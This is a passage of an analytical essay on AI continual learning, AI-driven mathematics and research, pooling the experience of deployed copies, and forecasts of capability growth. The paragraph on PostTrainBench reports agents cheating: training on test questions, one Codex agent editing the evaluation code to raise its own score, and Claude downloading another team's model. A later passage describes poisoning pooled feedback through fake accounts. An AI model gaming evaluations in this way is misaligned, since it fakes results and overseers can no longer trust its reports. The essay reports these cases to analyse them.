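Mathematicians disagree about how original such work is. Critics in Scientific American found that one of Astra's results combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019, and credited the model with superhuman patience but not a deep conceptual leap. A coauthor of the 2019 paper called the step "creative and at the same time elementary". The Riemann Hypothesis ought to be a harder test of originality. Tao told Patel in March that people prize it partly because they are fairly sure a proof needs a new kind of mathematics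 or a new connection between distant areas. But the proof is so long and rough that nobody can yet say which of these it contains, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*.

The answer would help test Byrnes's argument that a frozen model can't build far on deep new concepts that exist only in its context window. If the proof depends on many new ideas built on one another, and Anthropic did not retrain Claude on them along the way, he was probably wrong. If the proof is a very long combination of known ideas, it supports the commenter who told him that much research needs nothing deeper.

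People have also already stated the open problems precisely, usually decades ago, and decided that they matter. The economist Joshua Gans, whom Zvi quotes, argues that nobody has yet shown AI to be better than people at making conjectures or at final verification. Some mathematicians suspect that OpenAI's model proposed a few of the October questions itself, because they were so specific or so contrary to expert opinion. OpenAI didn't answer when Scientific American asked about this.

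### Research on AI itself

The companies' own figures suggest that AI now does a substantial share of their research. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic's own models made these ratings. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration*, also in September, that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks of a few days under human direction. People still set the priorities. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed a person to step in.

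Both companies sell the systems they rate and chose their own definitions. The rise at Anthropic is too large for generous rating alone to explain, but "leading" a piece of work does not necessarily mean being responsible for the idea behind it.

PostTrainBench is an outside test of a narrower skill, the post-training of small language models. Researchers from Tübingen, the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems and Thoughtful Lab gave coding agents a base model, a target benchmark and ten hours on one H100 chip to raise the model's score. The agents had to find the data, choose the training method and write all the code. The test used four base models and seven benchmarks, which covered mathematics, science, programming, tool use, conversation and health.

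Claude Opus 4.6 did best, averaging 23.2%. The untrained models averaged 7.5%, and versions that human teams had post-trained averaged 51.1%, so the agent closed 36% of the gap. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had scored 9.9% in September 2025, closing about 6% of the gap. Unlike the human teams, the agents were limited to ten hours on one chip, which put them at a disadvantage in this comparison. Several generations of models have appeared since.

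Some agents also cheated, and Clark reports that the more capable ones were better at it. Agents trained on the test questions or copied them into data they labelled synthetic. One Codex agent changed the evaluation code to raise its own score, and Claude once downloaded a model that somebody else had post-trained. An agent that controls the computer where the scorer runs can pass without succeeding at the task, which a proof checker mostly prevents. In the formula, f therefore depends on the agent as well as the scorer, and it may rise as agents improve. A developer who trained an automated researcher on such scores without catching the cheating would be training it to fake results.

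Achieving a high score is also different from producing a research finding. Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave Claude Opus 4.8 agents the research questions from two unpublished machine-learning papers. The agents did all of the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. A further run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions had a similar outcome. Two cases are too few to estimate a failure rate, and the original authors had spent months on their own answers, which may have affected how they judged the agents' work. Still, the comparison of fields would predict this split between engineering and research, because a computer can check whether code runs, while judging the quality of the findings in these studies took an expert.

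In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), Ramez Naam looked for acceleration in OpenAI's figures on its real research tasks. He used the length of task that OpenAI's models complete 80% of the time, and read the trend as flat. An 80% standard is much stricter than the more common 50%, and it may suit research better, because a researcher has to check every result if half of them could be wrong. This is one writer's reading of one company's tasks, but it seems at odds with Anthropic's steep rise. Both could be right if models now take on many more research tasks without becoming reliable at longer ones.

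John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI and now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, gave an explanation on Patel's podcast that fits both. He said that each new model catches up with people in some respects, and the work then stalls where the model's judgement is weakest or where it can't check itself. A model may write far more code than a person, he said, without making a researcher a hundred times more productive.

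Progress in mathematics doesn't necessarily speed up this work either. One of the October manuscripts improves the theoretical limit on how fast a computer can multiply large matrices, which takes up most of the computing in AI. It lowers the exponent from about 2.37 to 2.25, a huge step by the standards of the field. But a commentator quoted by Zvi had not found a case where the new method would be faster in practice.

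### A disputed enzyme

Biology provided a test outside these fields in September, when Anthropic announced that Claude had helped to discover a novel enzyme system. Reuters carried the claim on 23 September. A group in Copenhagen then said that it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude, as The New York Times reported in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*

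If the group is right, Claude started from the results of four years of laboratory work, which a model can't generate by practising on a computer. Claude could still have made a real contribution, since working out what many results mean together is a large part of biology. But the case would then be evidence that Claude was a useful assistant in a laboratory that already had the data and the local knowledge, and little evidence of whether a model could run the research.

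Similar arguments over credit occur in mathematics. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, who were working on Navier–Stokes themselves, alleged that OpenAI had gained access to their data and used their ideas, which OpenAI denied. A proof checker could at least settle whether the theorem held, whoever had thought of it. No such checker exists for the enzyme, so other laboratories have to repeat the experiments.

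### Could narrow researchers discover continual learning?

Some people who expect AGI soon accept that today's models learn badly on the job but think this won't matter for long. They think developers can train a superhuman AI researcher in fields where results are easy to score, run a million copies of it, and have them work out how to learn from experience. In his December 2025 essay, Patel compares this to a shopkeeper who loses money on every sale and plans to make it up in volume. He finds it "super implausible" that a system without a child's basic ability to learn will find the algorithm for general intelligence, which people have sought for most of a century. He also points out that laboratories teach models office skills, but this is weaker evidence against the plan because those skills earn money now.

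Kokotajlo, one of the writers of the *AI 2027* scenario, replied under the essay. In that scenario, developers improve continual learning bit by bit, updating their models every month and then every week, until automated research speeds the field up enough to find something more principled and more like human learning. He still expects this, but later than in the scenario. He thinks agents that can't learn continually could discover continual learning, because they need only make ordinary AI research much faster. He imagines a future "Claude Opus 7.7" that does basically all the coding, analyses experiments well and suggests sensible variations. If continual learning is 10 to 20 years away at the present pace, 5 to 15 years of work would remain when such a model might exist, a few years from now. He thinks the model could reduce that to 1 to 3 years.

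Kokotajlo is right that, logically, a researcher can find a method that produces an ability without having that ability. The people who taught computers to beat the world's best Go players were not among the best Go players. A better argument for Patel's position is that people acquire research judgement over years of seeing which ideas work. A model that can't learn from experience may therefore lack the judgement needed to find such a method.

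Kokotajlo's figures imply that research goes five times as fast. Let s be the share of a project's time that automation removes entirely. The project then runs

1 / (1 − s)

times as fast, so a fivefold gain needs s = 0.8. Imagine a ten-month project on a new way to update weights, with five months of coding, two of analysing results, two of waiting for training runs and one of deciding what to try. If a model did all the coding and analysis instantly, three months would remain, and the project would go 3.3 times as fast. To reach five, somebody would also have to remove a month of waiting or deciding.

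So his estimate assumes either that coding and analysis take up more of the work than this, or that automated researchers also choose better experiments and need fewer of them. The second assumption is about judgement, and he makes it when he supposes that the model will be good at suggesting variations on an experiment. But suggesting variations is easier than noticing that a whole line of work is failing. The closest evidence on this is the two rejected results in Kirgis and colleagues' study, which support Patel, though only for last summer's models.

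Patel's view assumes that quantity can't make up for poor judgement. In mathematics, it partly could. OpenAI's model failed on nine problems in ten, but its few successes were still useful because a checker could often identify them. A million mediocre researchers with a perfect scorer would be very productive. Continual learning has no such scorer. Its tests take a long time, and methods that do well on one test, such as replacing outdated facts, can do badly on another.

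Both assume, without saying so, that there will be enough computing power. Easier coding produces more ideas to test, but the tests compete for the same chips. Small experiments are a poor guide in this area because the amount a network forgets changes with its size, and researchers disagree about whether larger networks forget more or less. A method that works on a model with 8 billion weights has to be tried on a much larger one before anybody can rely on it, and only a few companies can afford many such trials. If those trials limit the pace of research, a thousand more automated programmers would spend most of their time waiting for chips. On Patel's podcast, O'Neill, who heads model training at Baseten, described the opposite belief, that once an agent is even slightly better than every human at AI research, running hundreds of thousands of copies in parallel will outweigh every other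 bottleneck.

The wait for feedback may be worse still. If each test of a new method followed an assistant through six months in one job, 100 successive rounds of tests would take 50 years. Researchers will have to use shorter substitutes, such as replaying a recorded job at high speed. A recording doesn't include anyone's reaction to a new draft the assistant writes, so replays will suit some jobs much better than others.

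In programming, the reactions of real users provide quicker feedback. Cursor already uses them to update its model more often than once a week, the rate in Kokotajlo's scenario, though the gains it reported were modest. Yudkowsky, whom Zvi quotes on the Riemann proof, expects the methods behind the proof to extend to anything that people can definitely test, including improvements to AI. A method for learning on the job from programmers' reactions would meet that condition. A system that used it might become very good at one company's codebase, but researchers would still have to test whether the same method could teach it to recognise a macrophage on one laboratory's slides.

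## How deployed copies could pool what they learn

If an assistant learned to recognise one laboratory's macrophages, its developer would want every other copy to have the skill. People pass on experience slowly, by teaching and writing, and much of it is lost when they retire. Copies of a model start with the same weights, so a developer could in principle train one model on what thousands of copies have encountered, then update every copy with the result. Patel expects this pooled learning to drive most of the improvement in AI once systems can learn as people do.

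### The cycle

Beren Millidge suggested the basic scheme to Patel in conversation. Specialist agents do paid work, each with a small reasoning core of the kind Karpathy proposed plus the knowledge its job requires. They return what they have learned to a "hive mind" model, which trains on it in batches by distillation. The developer then makes new specialists from the improved model and deploys them.

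Robot makers already run a simple version of this. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning while Deploying*, put 16 two-armed robots to work on eight tasks, including restocking groceries and brewing tea. All the robots used the same model. A central program trained it on their attempts and on occasional corrections from people, then sent updated versions back to the robots. The procedure typically needed only a few hours of robot work, and the average success rate reached 95%. Cursor's five-hour updates follow much the same cycle for programmers, though every user gets the same general-purpose model.

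Letting each copy update its own weights and then adding the changes together can fail, as the two-weight model shows. Suppose two copies start at (0, 0), and one learns task A while the other learns task B. The first moves to (1, 0). The second doesn't move, because it already gives B's correct answer, 0. Adding the changes gives (1, 0), which is right on A but outputs 0.8 on B. Training one model on both examples finds weights that solve both tasks. A central model therefore learns more reliably from the copies' experience than from their finished weights, but this requires the experience to leave the workplace.

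### Collecting and filtering the experience

Many customers won't let a developer train a central model on their data. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of learning during deployment, points out that privacy and governance rules often prevent a developer from logging user feedback and proprietary data centrally. Removing names may not be enough to keep the data confidential. If the press officer's assistant drafts a merger announcement on Monday and the central model trains on it that night, a journalist who asks the model about the company on Tuesday might get a hint of the merger. The records that are most useful for training, because nothing like them is on the web, are often the ones a company most wants to keep private.

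A company can instead pool its agents' experience internally. *Learning on the Job* (2026) tested agents that stored the feedback they received at work while their weights stayed frozen. The stored feedback also helped other models, so a company could share one agent's experience with the rest without training anything or sending records to the developer. However, other companies would not receive the lessons, and a company with five copies would have little to pool.

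Feedback that does reach the developer can be wrong. In *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs*, Corrêa, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned each model on outputs that users of the previous model had selected. The later models planned much better and found far longer plans than the first model could. Corrêa and colleagues also show mathematically that training on user-selected outputs in this way amounts to reinforcement learning with a reward that nobody has explicitly defined. If press officers tend to keep drafts that flatter their chief executives, the next model will flatter chief executives, even though the developer never asked for that.

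An attacker could also give bad feedback on purpose, for example by opening 500 accounts and praising every draft that mentions a certain product. If each copy learned separately, this would harm only the attacker's own copies, but pooling would spread the harm to everyone. One defence is to accept a lesson only when several unrelated customers confirm it. That would also discard true lessons that only one customer has had the chance to learn, which are a large part of the reason for pooling.

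Training only on the successes isn't enough either. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes a system in which up to 96 robots learned to pack a phone and its accessories into a box. Operators marked each attempt as a success or a failure. After a failure, software took up to three seconds of what the robot had seen shortly before the end, searched all the robots' successful attempts for similar moments, and focused training on what the robots had done in those moments. With 16 robots, the success rate rose from 79.2% to 86.7%. When the researchers switched off the search and sampled the successful attempts evenly, the rate instead fell from 79.2% to 64.2%.

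### Merging lessons that conflict

A central model trained on every firm's corrections would learn to write "customers" or "clients", whichever is more common, and would be wrong at every firm that uses the other.

*Learning from Others, Acting for You* (2026) handles this by separating procedures from preferences. Its agents share a pool of written experiences, each tied to a recognisable kind of task. An entry can list which preferences an agent needs to find out, but not what any user's preferences are. An entry on press releases, for example, might include a step to check what the company calls its customers. The current user's instructions and preferences override the shared advice, and the model that maintains the pool is instructed to leave out names, addresses and dates. This also helps with privacy, as long as the model follows its instructions. The approach works less well for skills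 that are hard to split into general procedures and local details. If one laboratory's stain makes macrophages dark and another's makes them pale, the central model has to learn how the stain changes their appearance, which neither laboratory's records would show alone.

Training data with too little variety can do more harm than conflicting data. In an earlier stage of the phone-packing study, people corrected the robots as they worked. On a different task, plugging in a phone charger, training on corrections from a single robot cut the model's success rate on other robots from 15.8% to 0.8%. Training on corrections from four robots raised it to 59.2%. *Learning from Fleet Experience* suggests that the single-robot model had adapted too closely to one robot's surroundings and one operator's habits.

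Written lessons are hard to merge in large numbers. In *Combee*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) had agents write down what they learned from each task, then had a language model combine these reflections into a shared playbook. On a set of financial calculations, adding one reflection at a time produced a playbook with 264 entries and an accuracy of 87.0%, while combining 100 at once produced 21 entries and an accuracy of 72.5%. When combining 100, the model kept general advice and dropped specific points, such as how to round in a particular formula, even though all the reflections fitted in its context window.

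Their remedy is to merge in stages. For n reflections, the system makes about √n groups, merges each group, and then merges the results. It also puts two copies of every reflection into the shuffle, so that each has a second chance to survive. These are some results on AppWorld, a test of tasks that use several apps:

| Reflections merged at once | Average score | Training time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
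| No learning | 53.3 | 0 |
| 1 | 58.1 | 86 |
| 10 | 65.4 | 19 |
| 40 | 55.7 | 5 |
| 40, in stages | 65.8 | 7 |

Merging ten at a time did better than learning from one at a time, so pooling can improve the lessons as well as speed up the work. Forty is still far fewer than 10,000 copies would produce. Merging that much output would take more stages, giving the model more chances to drop something useful.

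Training the lessons into the weights can also cause forgetting, since the copies' records cover only what customers asked for lately. Wang and colleagues mixed old data with the new. *ESI* (2026) describes a similar cycle for robots directed by a language model, in which each round of training uses suitable records from all the earlier rounds. *ESI* also points out that improving the agent changes what the next round collects. Once an assistant stops making a certain mistake, its new records no longer include corrections of it, so a developer that deletes the old records may lose the only examples that teach the assistant to avoid it.

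### Putting the new model to work

The last step is to replace the copies, and the cost depends on how much they differ. A model with 70 billion weights is about 140 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. When all customers use the same weights, one loaded copy can serve many of them at once. A customer with its own full set of weights would need at least two 80-gigabyte chips reserved around the clock. At an assumed $3 per chip-hour, that is about $53,000 a year.

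Low-rank adapters make specialists far cheaper. An adapter with 0.4% as many parameters as the full model would take up about 0.6 gigabytes, and many customers could share the chips that hold the main weights. But each adapter is trained to correct a particular version of the main model, so when the developer replaces that version, it has to test every adapter again and probably retrain many of them. With one adapter for each of 10,000 customers and weekly updates, the developer would have to run 10,000 sets of tests a week. Notes files carry over to a new model much better.

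Replacing the model more often doesn't always help. In the phone-packing experiment with 16 robots, sending out new weights every 500 training steps gave 86.7% success, compared with 75.0% for every 100 steps and 80.0% for every 1,500. Each figure comes from 120 trials, so the gap between 86.7% and 80.0% could be chance. Developers would have to test different schedules to find the best one for each job.

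### How fast experience would accumulate

Suppose a developer has 10,000 copies in the same occupation, all working around the clock. Together they collect

10,000 × 24 = 240,000 hours

of experience a day. If the system needs 1,000 times as much experience as a person, the figure Kokotajlo used, the day's work is worth

240,000 / 1,000 = 240 human hours

or 30 eight-hour days. The central model would get through a working year of 240 days in just over a week, even though each copy learns very badly.

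The factor of 1,000 is Kokotajlo's guess, and the result depends heavily on it. At 30,000, the 10,000 copies together would learn only as fast as one employee. Even at 1,000, splitting the copies evenly among 100 occupations would give each occupation the equivalent of 2.4 human hours of practice a day, less than one employee gets, unless practice in one occupation carried over to others. A much larger fleet would change this. *what will gpt 2030 look like*, a 2023 forecast, estimated that copies with identical weights could gain 2,500 human years of learning in a day, which would take about a million copies that each learn as efficiently as a person. With Kokotajlo's factor, the gain would be two and a half years per day.

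Counting hours also exaggerates how much the copies learn. Ten thousand assistants writing similar announcements will meet many of the same situations, and running more of them doesn't shorten the wait for results that take a long time to arrive.

### Skills with too few trials

Kokotajlo gives the example of winning a war. Pooling can't teach copies to do this, because they would need to learn from many separate attempts with known outcomes. Ten thousand copies advising the same army would all see the same campaign and the same result. If a general learns something important from three campaigns, a system that needs 1,000 times as much experience would need 3,000 campaigns, and there have not been 3,000 wars with modern weapons.

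Much of the work in a war is repetitive, and copies could learn from thousands of cases how to schedule lorries, repair engines or read satellite photographs. Developers could also let copies fight simulated wars, but a simulation contains only what its builders know or assume about how an enemy behaves, and a model trained on it might learn to exploit the builders' mistakes. It would be hard to tell which lessons were correct without testing them in a real war.

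The same limit applies to cases that are rare for everybody, such as a central bank's response to a new kind of financial crisis. Pooling helps most when an event is rare in each workplace but common across all of them combined. The press officer may handle one product recall in her career. If a thousand press offices share their experience, the model may learn from dozens of recalls in a year, and so learn more about them than she ever could.

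### Diminishing returns

Patel expects each additional copy to teach the central model less than the one before. The first 1,000 AI consultants would learn a great deal, and the next 1,000 would add less. He doubts that the millionth would often see something important that the other 999,999 had missed. He guesses that the benefit may follow a power law in the number of copies, as the benefit of more computing power does in pretraining.

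To see what that would mean, suppose the error rate falls as n^(−0.3), where n is the number of copies and a single copy's error rate counts as 100%. Then

1,000^(−0.3) ≈ 0.13

1,000,000^(−0.3) ≈ 0.016

The first 1,000 copies cut errors to 13% of the starting level, and a million cut them to 1.6%. Each halving of the error rate takes about ten times as many copies. The exponent is an assumption, and at −0.1 a million copies would cut errors only to 25%. Some errors may also remain however much experience the copies collect. *Teach and Grow* (2026), a proposal for robots that learn after deployment, predicts a power law that levels off at a floor, and measures experience by how reliable, new and reusable it is instead of by its volume. With a floor at 5% of the starting level, a million copies would cut errors to 6.5%.

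The later gains can still matter a lot in long jobs. If a single copy gets 10% of steps wrong, pooling what 1,000 copies learn lowers the error rate to 1.26%, and pooling across a million lowers it to 0.16%. A job that requires 100 correct steps in a row would then succeed 28% of the time with 1,000 copies and 85% with a million. Patel's consultants might therefore become much more useful even if they keep learning little from each additional copy.

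No public study gives such a curve for language agents at work. The phone-packing study has one for robots. Each robot collected data for the same length of time, so a larger fleet also had more data. The last column shows what would have happened if failures had fallen as n^(−0.3) from the four-robot result:

| Robots | Failures measured (%) | Failures with exponent −0.3 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 49.2 | 49.2 |
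| 8 | 29.2 | 39.9 |
| 16 | 13.3 | 32.4 |
| 32 | 7.5 | 26.4 |
| 64 | 5.0 | 21.4 |
| 96 | 1.7 | 18.9 |

Between four and 96 robots, the measured failures fell roughly in proportion to 1/n, much faster than the assumed curve. But training with fleets of four and eight raised the model's failure rate above its original 20.8%, so part of the steep fall is a return to that level. *Learning from Fleet Experience* suggests that small fleets had too few successful attempts to match the variety of failures. The 96-robot result is also based on only two failures in 120 trials, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 6%. On another task, assembling a stool, doubling the fleet from 16 to 32 robots barely changed the success rate, from 92.5% to 93.3%.

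Packing one kind of box can go wrong in a limited number of ways, and a fleet of 96 may meet nearly all of them in a day. Consulting has a much longer list of rare problems, so its curve is probably flatter and continues for longer. In a very different setting, *Towards a Densing Law for User Representation Learning at Billion-Scale Capacity* (2026) trained models to represent consumers from records of their past behaviour, and found that the gains flattened beyond about 30 million users and 60 days of history. Those models learned from passive records without anyone correcting them, so the result is a better guide to the value of ordinary usage logs than of feedback on finished work.

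### Whether the first company would stay ahead

Pooling seems to favour whichever company does it first. Its model attracts the most customers and learns the most from their work, which improves the model and attracts more customers. Patel accepts that if one company suddenly had a complete solution to continual learning, it would be "game set match", a phrase he takes from Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive.

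Patel doesn't expect that to happen, because he thinks continual learning will arrive in stages, as in-context learning did. GPT-3 demonstrated in-context learning in 2020, and developers have been improving it since. He expects that some company will make a partial advance, and that rivals will work out the method by using the product and soon have a slightly better version. He also points to earlier advantages that people expected to compound, such as user engagement with chatbots and synthetic data. None of them stopped the leading companies from overtaking one another every month or so. He isn't sure why, but suggests the reason is that rivals hire each other's staff, hear rumours and reverse-engineer products.

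The diminishing returns support his argument. Suppose two companies deploy equal numbers of copies, but one starts six months earlier, and each company's errors are proportional to its total experience raised to the power −0.3. A year after the leader starts, it has twice as much experience as its rival and makes 19% fewer errors. After two years, it has a third more experience and makes 8% fewer errors. The advantage of a head start shrinks unless it attracts more customers. If the leader wins enough customers to keep ten times its rival's experience, it will always make half as many errors, and customers with long, delicate jobs may have good reason to stay.

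Patel's reply is weaker on this second possibility. Rivals can copy a method by studying a product, but they can't copy its private records that way, though they could train on the product's answers. Chat logs are also a poor precedent because they usually don't show whether the chatbot's advice worked, while the records of an agent that does a whole job may show whether the customer accepted the report or the software ran. Such records could be worth much more than the chat data that failed to produce a lasting lead.

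Customers also have some power, because a company that keeps its agents' lessons in its own files may be able to take them elsewhere. In *Learning on the Job*, stored feedback remained useful when the researchers moved it between models, in both directions. If that also holds between rival developers' products, a customer could switch without starting again. Other customers may refuse to contribute to a shared model. Clark reports that two Stanford professors, Yejin Choi and Carlos Guestrin, have raised $110 million for Noeri, a start-up that wants thousands of powerful models to draw on the proprietary data of separate organisations.

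A lasting lead therefore seems most likely in fields where customers let the developer train on their work, results are clear, and rare cases matter a lot. Programming already meets the first two conditions, at least for some customers. Rare cases matter more in law or medicine, but clients and patients have stronger reasons to withhold their records.

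## How far learning after release would change capability growth

AI systems have improved quickly with very little learning after release, so continual learning would add to an already fast pace. Gaps in both of the best-known measures of that pace make it hard to say how much continual learning would add.

### The pace so far

Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks into a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4 scored about 126 in March 2023, GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch estimated that the best score had grown by about 15 points a year since April 2024, almost twice the earlier rate. Its September 2026 analysis estimated 14 points a year, and the scores rose by about 16 points a year from GPT-5 to Astra.

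A point on the index doesn't correspond to a fixed amount of useful work. The index also wouldn't measure most of what a model learned after release, because testers normally clear its memory before each question.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of tasks a model can complete half the time, in hours of work for a skilled person. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), it found that this length had doubled every 89 days since 2024, a 17-fold rise per year. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) gives a doubling time of about four months, an eightfold rise per year. But METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and Claude Mythos Preview had reached at least 16 hours by May, so those tasks can't show whether the trend continued in later models. The LessWrong post *METR Time Horizons* predicted that the trend would slow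 in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizeable share of computing spending.

Some lessons from use already reach the weights during this growth, because a developer can train each new model on tasks that users found the previous one bad at. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8 in May 2026, Opus 5 in July and Opus 5.5 in September, so the delay for a common complaint may be only a few months. A customer can't count on its own lessons being included, however.

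### A one-time gain or a faster rate

Suppose, to take the most favourable case, that all progress came from experience with deployed models, and that each lesson took six months to reach a new version. The score of the current model at time t would be

S(t) = S₀ + r(t − d)

where r is the growth rate, 15 points a year, and d is the delay in years. If continual learning cut the delay from six months to one, the score would rise by

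15 × 5/12 = 6.25 points

and then go on growing at 15 points a year. Users would be five months ahead of where they would have been, and would stay five months ahead.

The real gain from a shorter delay would be smaller, because much progress comes from more computing power, better designs and data that developers buy. If experience gained after release supplied a fifth of that progress, the gain would be 1.25 points.

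A one-time gain can also look like a faster rate of progress if a trend line is fitted only to the period when the gain occurs. If the delay shrank steadily over one year, the index would rise by about 21 points that year, 1.4 times the usual amount, and then go back to rising by 15 points a year.

Learning after release raises the rate of capability growth only if it adds something every year that the developer would not have obtained otherwise, and later models inherit it. Suppose a developer replaces its model every three months, and each model gains 2 points from use before it is replaced. If what a model learned is lost when it is replaced, users are never more than 2 points above the old trend. If each successor inherits those gains and adds 2 points of its own, growth rises from 15 to 23 points a year. The actual effect would probably fall between these two cases, because the successor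 would have learned some of the same things anyway.

The nearest precedent is the arrival of reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer. Epoch AI found that they brought both a one-off jump in capability and a trend two to three times as fast as that of other models. However, several other curves fitted each measure about as well, and one of the four measures showed no acceleration. Developers also changed several things within a few months, including how much reinforcement learning they did and how much computing a model used for each answer.

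The estimate is even less stable when it depends on one new model. After Mythos Preview, Anthropic looked for a change in growth on its own version of the index. It found that growth had risen from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year if the change began with Opus 4.5, and from 15.7 to 67.4 if it began with Opus 4.6. Todd cautioned in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Mythos was a single data point, and that its gain might have come from an unusually large increase in training compute that Anthropic couldn't repeat.

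### The case for a sudden gain

*Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* argues that most of the parts needed for continual learning already exist. An overhang here is unused ability that one missing part would release. Models have been trained on almost the whole public internet, and a context window of 128,000 tokens can hold a 300-page book, but nothing connects the long-term memory formed in training with the short-term memory in the context window. A good connection could let existing models improve quickly without becoming larger.

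The post's evidence comes from two Google designs, Titans and Hope. Titans adds a small memory network whose weights change while the model reads, and change more when the text is surprising. Hope, the Nested Learning model, has some blocks that change quickly and others that change slowly. In one experiment, the researchers put these blocks into an existing Llama model with 8 billion weights and trained it further on 15 billion tokens. They then had it learn to translate Manchu and Kalamang, two languages with few written resources, one after the other. With ordinary in-context learning, the model lost much of the first language when it learned the second, but with three levels of memory it did nearly as well as when it learned one language alone.

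This is good evidence that changing weights can help a model retain what it has just read. But the largest Titans model had 760 million weights, and the largest Hope model trained from scratch had 1.3 billion. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told the publication Transformer that the method was probably "just making the model forget a little bit less". Google's benchmarks did not test whether Hope could learn new skills in real work. When an investor asked Ali Behrouz, the lead researcher, how far his results went toward full continual learning, Behrouz said they might be enough but he doubted it.

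Adding the missing connection from the context window to the weights would preserve only what the model had learned in the window. In Asawa and colleagues' tests, the best system had access to its full history and still captured only about a quarter of the possible improvement. A perfect connection would have made that quarter permanent. To get the rest, the model would have to learn better from the same experience, which more storage would not achieve.

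Cost would probably also make continual learning arrive in stages, because separate weights for each user are expensive to run. According to the post, the first uses will probably be updates that a developer can compute once and share widely, followed by paid services that train a version on a company's own code and messages. A company that pays a senior engineer $200,000 a year might find even an expensive service worthwhile, but most users of an ordinary chatbot would not.

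### The case for slow or modest effects

Companies' releases so far fit Patel's forecast of gradual progress over five to ten years from December 2025. Cursor's frequent updates, for example, improved measures of user satisfaction by only 2 or 3%.

Gradual improvement in sample efficiency could still produce a sudden change in use, because people may not adopt an agent until training it takes little enough effort. In a comment on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander's blog, a reader imagines an agent that learns a hundred times more slowly than a person. Somebody would have to show it a task 500 to 1,000 times and correct a bad habit 200 times, so hardly anyone would bother. If the number of corrections halved every year, it would fall from 200 to 25 in three years, with little effect on most offices. After another three years it would be about three, and the agent would be easier to train than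 many new employees.

If research on continual learning went twice as fast as Patel assumed, his timetable of five to ten years would shrink to two and a half to five. The recent acceleration in research may not extend to continual learning, though, because a new way to learn on the job is much harder to test than a new way to solve mathematics problems.

In a LessWrong discussion, Vladimir Nesov expects early forms of continual learning to matter less than people hope. He thinks developers will probably produce something like an endless context window, with little loss of quality, in 2026 or 2027. He treats the "first day on the job" problem as separate, and thinks solving it would require reinforcement learning on the obscure things one particular copy has to deal with. He thinks an endless window might increase revenue only modestly and do even less to bring AGI closer. He also expects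 the first methods to change perhaps 1% of the weights or less, so that developers can keep serving many users in a batch.

Nesov thinks a more general form of reinforcement learning before release could improve capabilities more. For example, a model might practise predicting text, without anyone building each task by hand. This would make it more reliable at ordinary work but no better at adapting to a specific job.

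In the CLaaS experiment, a small adapter nearly tripled a model's success at resisting attacks, which suggests that a small change to the weights can have a large effect. But a program scored every reply, so this was close to the targeted practice that Nesov considers necessary. His forecast seems most plausible for offices where such feedback is rare. It is less convincing for programming, where tests and users' reactions provide feedback constantly, and programming is a large part of AI research.

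### Whether AI needs it at all

Some people doubt that progress depends on solving continual learning. Lampinen thinks existing techniques may be enough, and Lambert trusts in scaling. Zvi wrote, in a passage that Transformer quotes, that models stuck near their current level without continual learning would still have "a transformational impact".

Their best evidence is how much has happened without continual learning. According to Zvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, an annual rate of about $67 billion. In December 2025, Patel had predicted that by 2030 models would start to earn hundreds of billions and there would be significant progress on continual learning. One company is already well on the way to that revenue with models whose weights don't change between releases. But this doesn't address his point about skills specific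 to one workplace, since customers can spend a lot on a coding model and still be unable to teach it those skills.

Scott Alexander takes a different approach in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*. He doesn't discuss continual learning by name. He grants, for the sake of argument, that language models can't become AGI and that a new method is necessary, and asks how long it might take to arrive. He uses Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted a years will probably last about a years more. In its usual form, the chance of having to wait longer than t is

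P(wait > t) = a / (a + t)

This probability is three quarters at t = a/3 and falls to one half at t = a. The transformer appeared nine years ago, so the rule gives a 25% chance of an equally important advance within three years. Alexander dates modern deep learning to 2010, which gives a 25% chance of an equally large advance within about five years. He considers these estimates cautious because the number of AI researchers has grown quickly and AI itself will soon contribute to the research.

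The answer depends heavily on the starting date. If the count starts with McCloskey and Cohen's 1989 work on forgetting, the chance of a solution reaches 25% only after about 12 more years, and 50% after 37. The rule doesn't specify which date to use. Alexander's choice suits a field that regularly produces large advances of some kind, while the older date suits a single problem that has remained unsolved through several of them.

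Alexander also thinks a new method would probably continue the existing trend. He argues that laboratories have little reason to risk a different approach while scaling still works, and that when it stops working they will try the proposals they already have and carry on from the same point. They also have enough computing power to scale a new method quickly, whereas scaling the transformer took most of the five years between its invention and ChatGPT. If he is right, continual learning might keep growth at 15 points a year after older methods fade, without a visible jump.

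Readers of Astral Codex Ten disagreed about how much learning after release would change capability growth. One called continual learning the main bottleneck for the most dramatic outcomes, arguing that every system that is superhuman today is a continual learner in some narrow field, and that a general one might improve just as far. Another replied that new models already learn continually during reinforcement learning, before their developers freeze them, and that this had not caused runaway improvement. The same discussion included a commercial point, that if a developer trains a new model every couple of months, a company that has taught its own copy for a year has to start again when it upgrades or keep using the older model.

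The reply about reinforcement learning is only partly convincing. Training before release uses tasks that developers have already built, while a general continual learner would find its own. But game-playing programs became superhuman where they could practise millions of times and have their results scored with perfect accuracy, and most work allows neither.

### The loop with AI research

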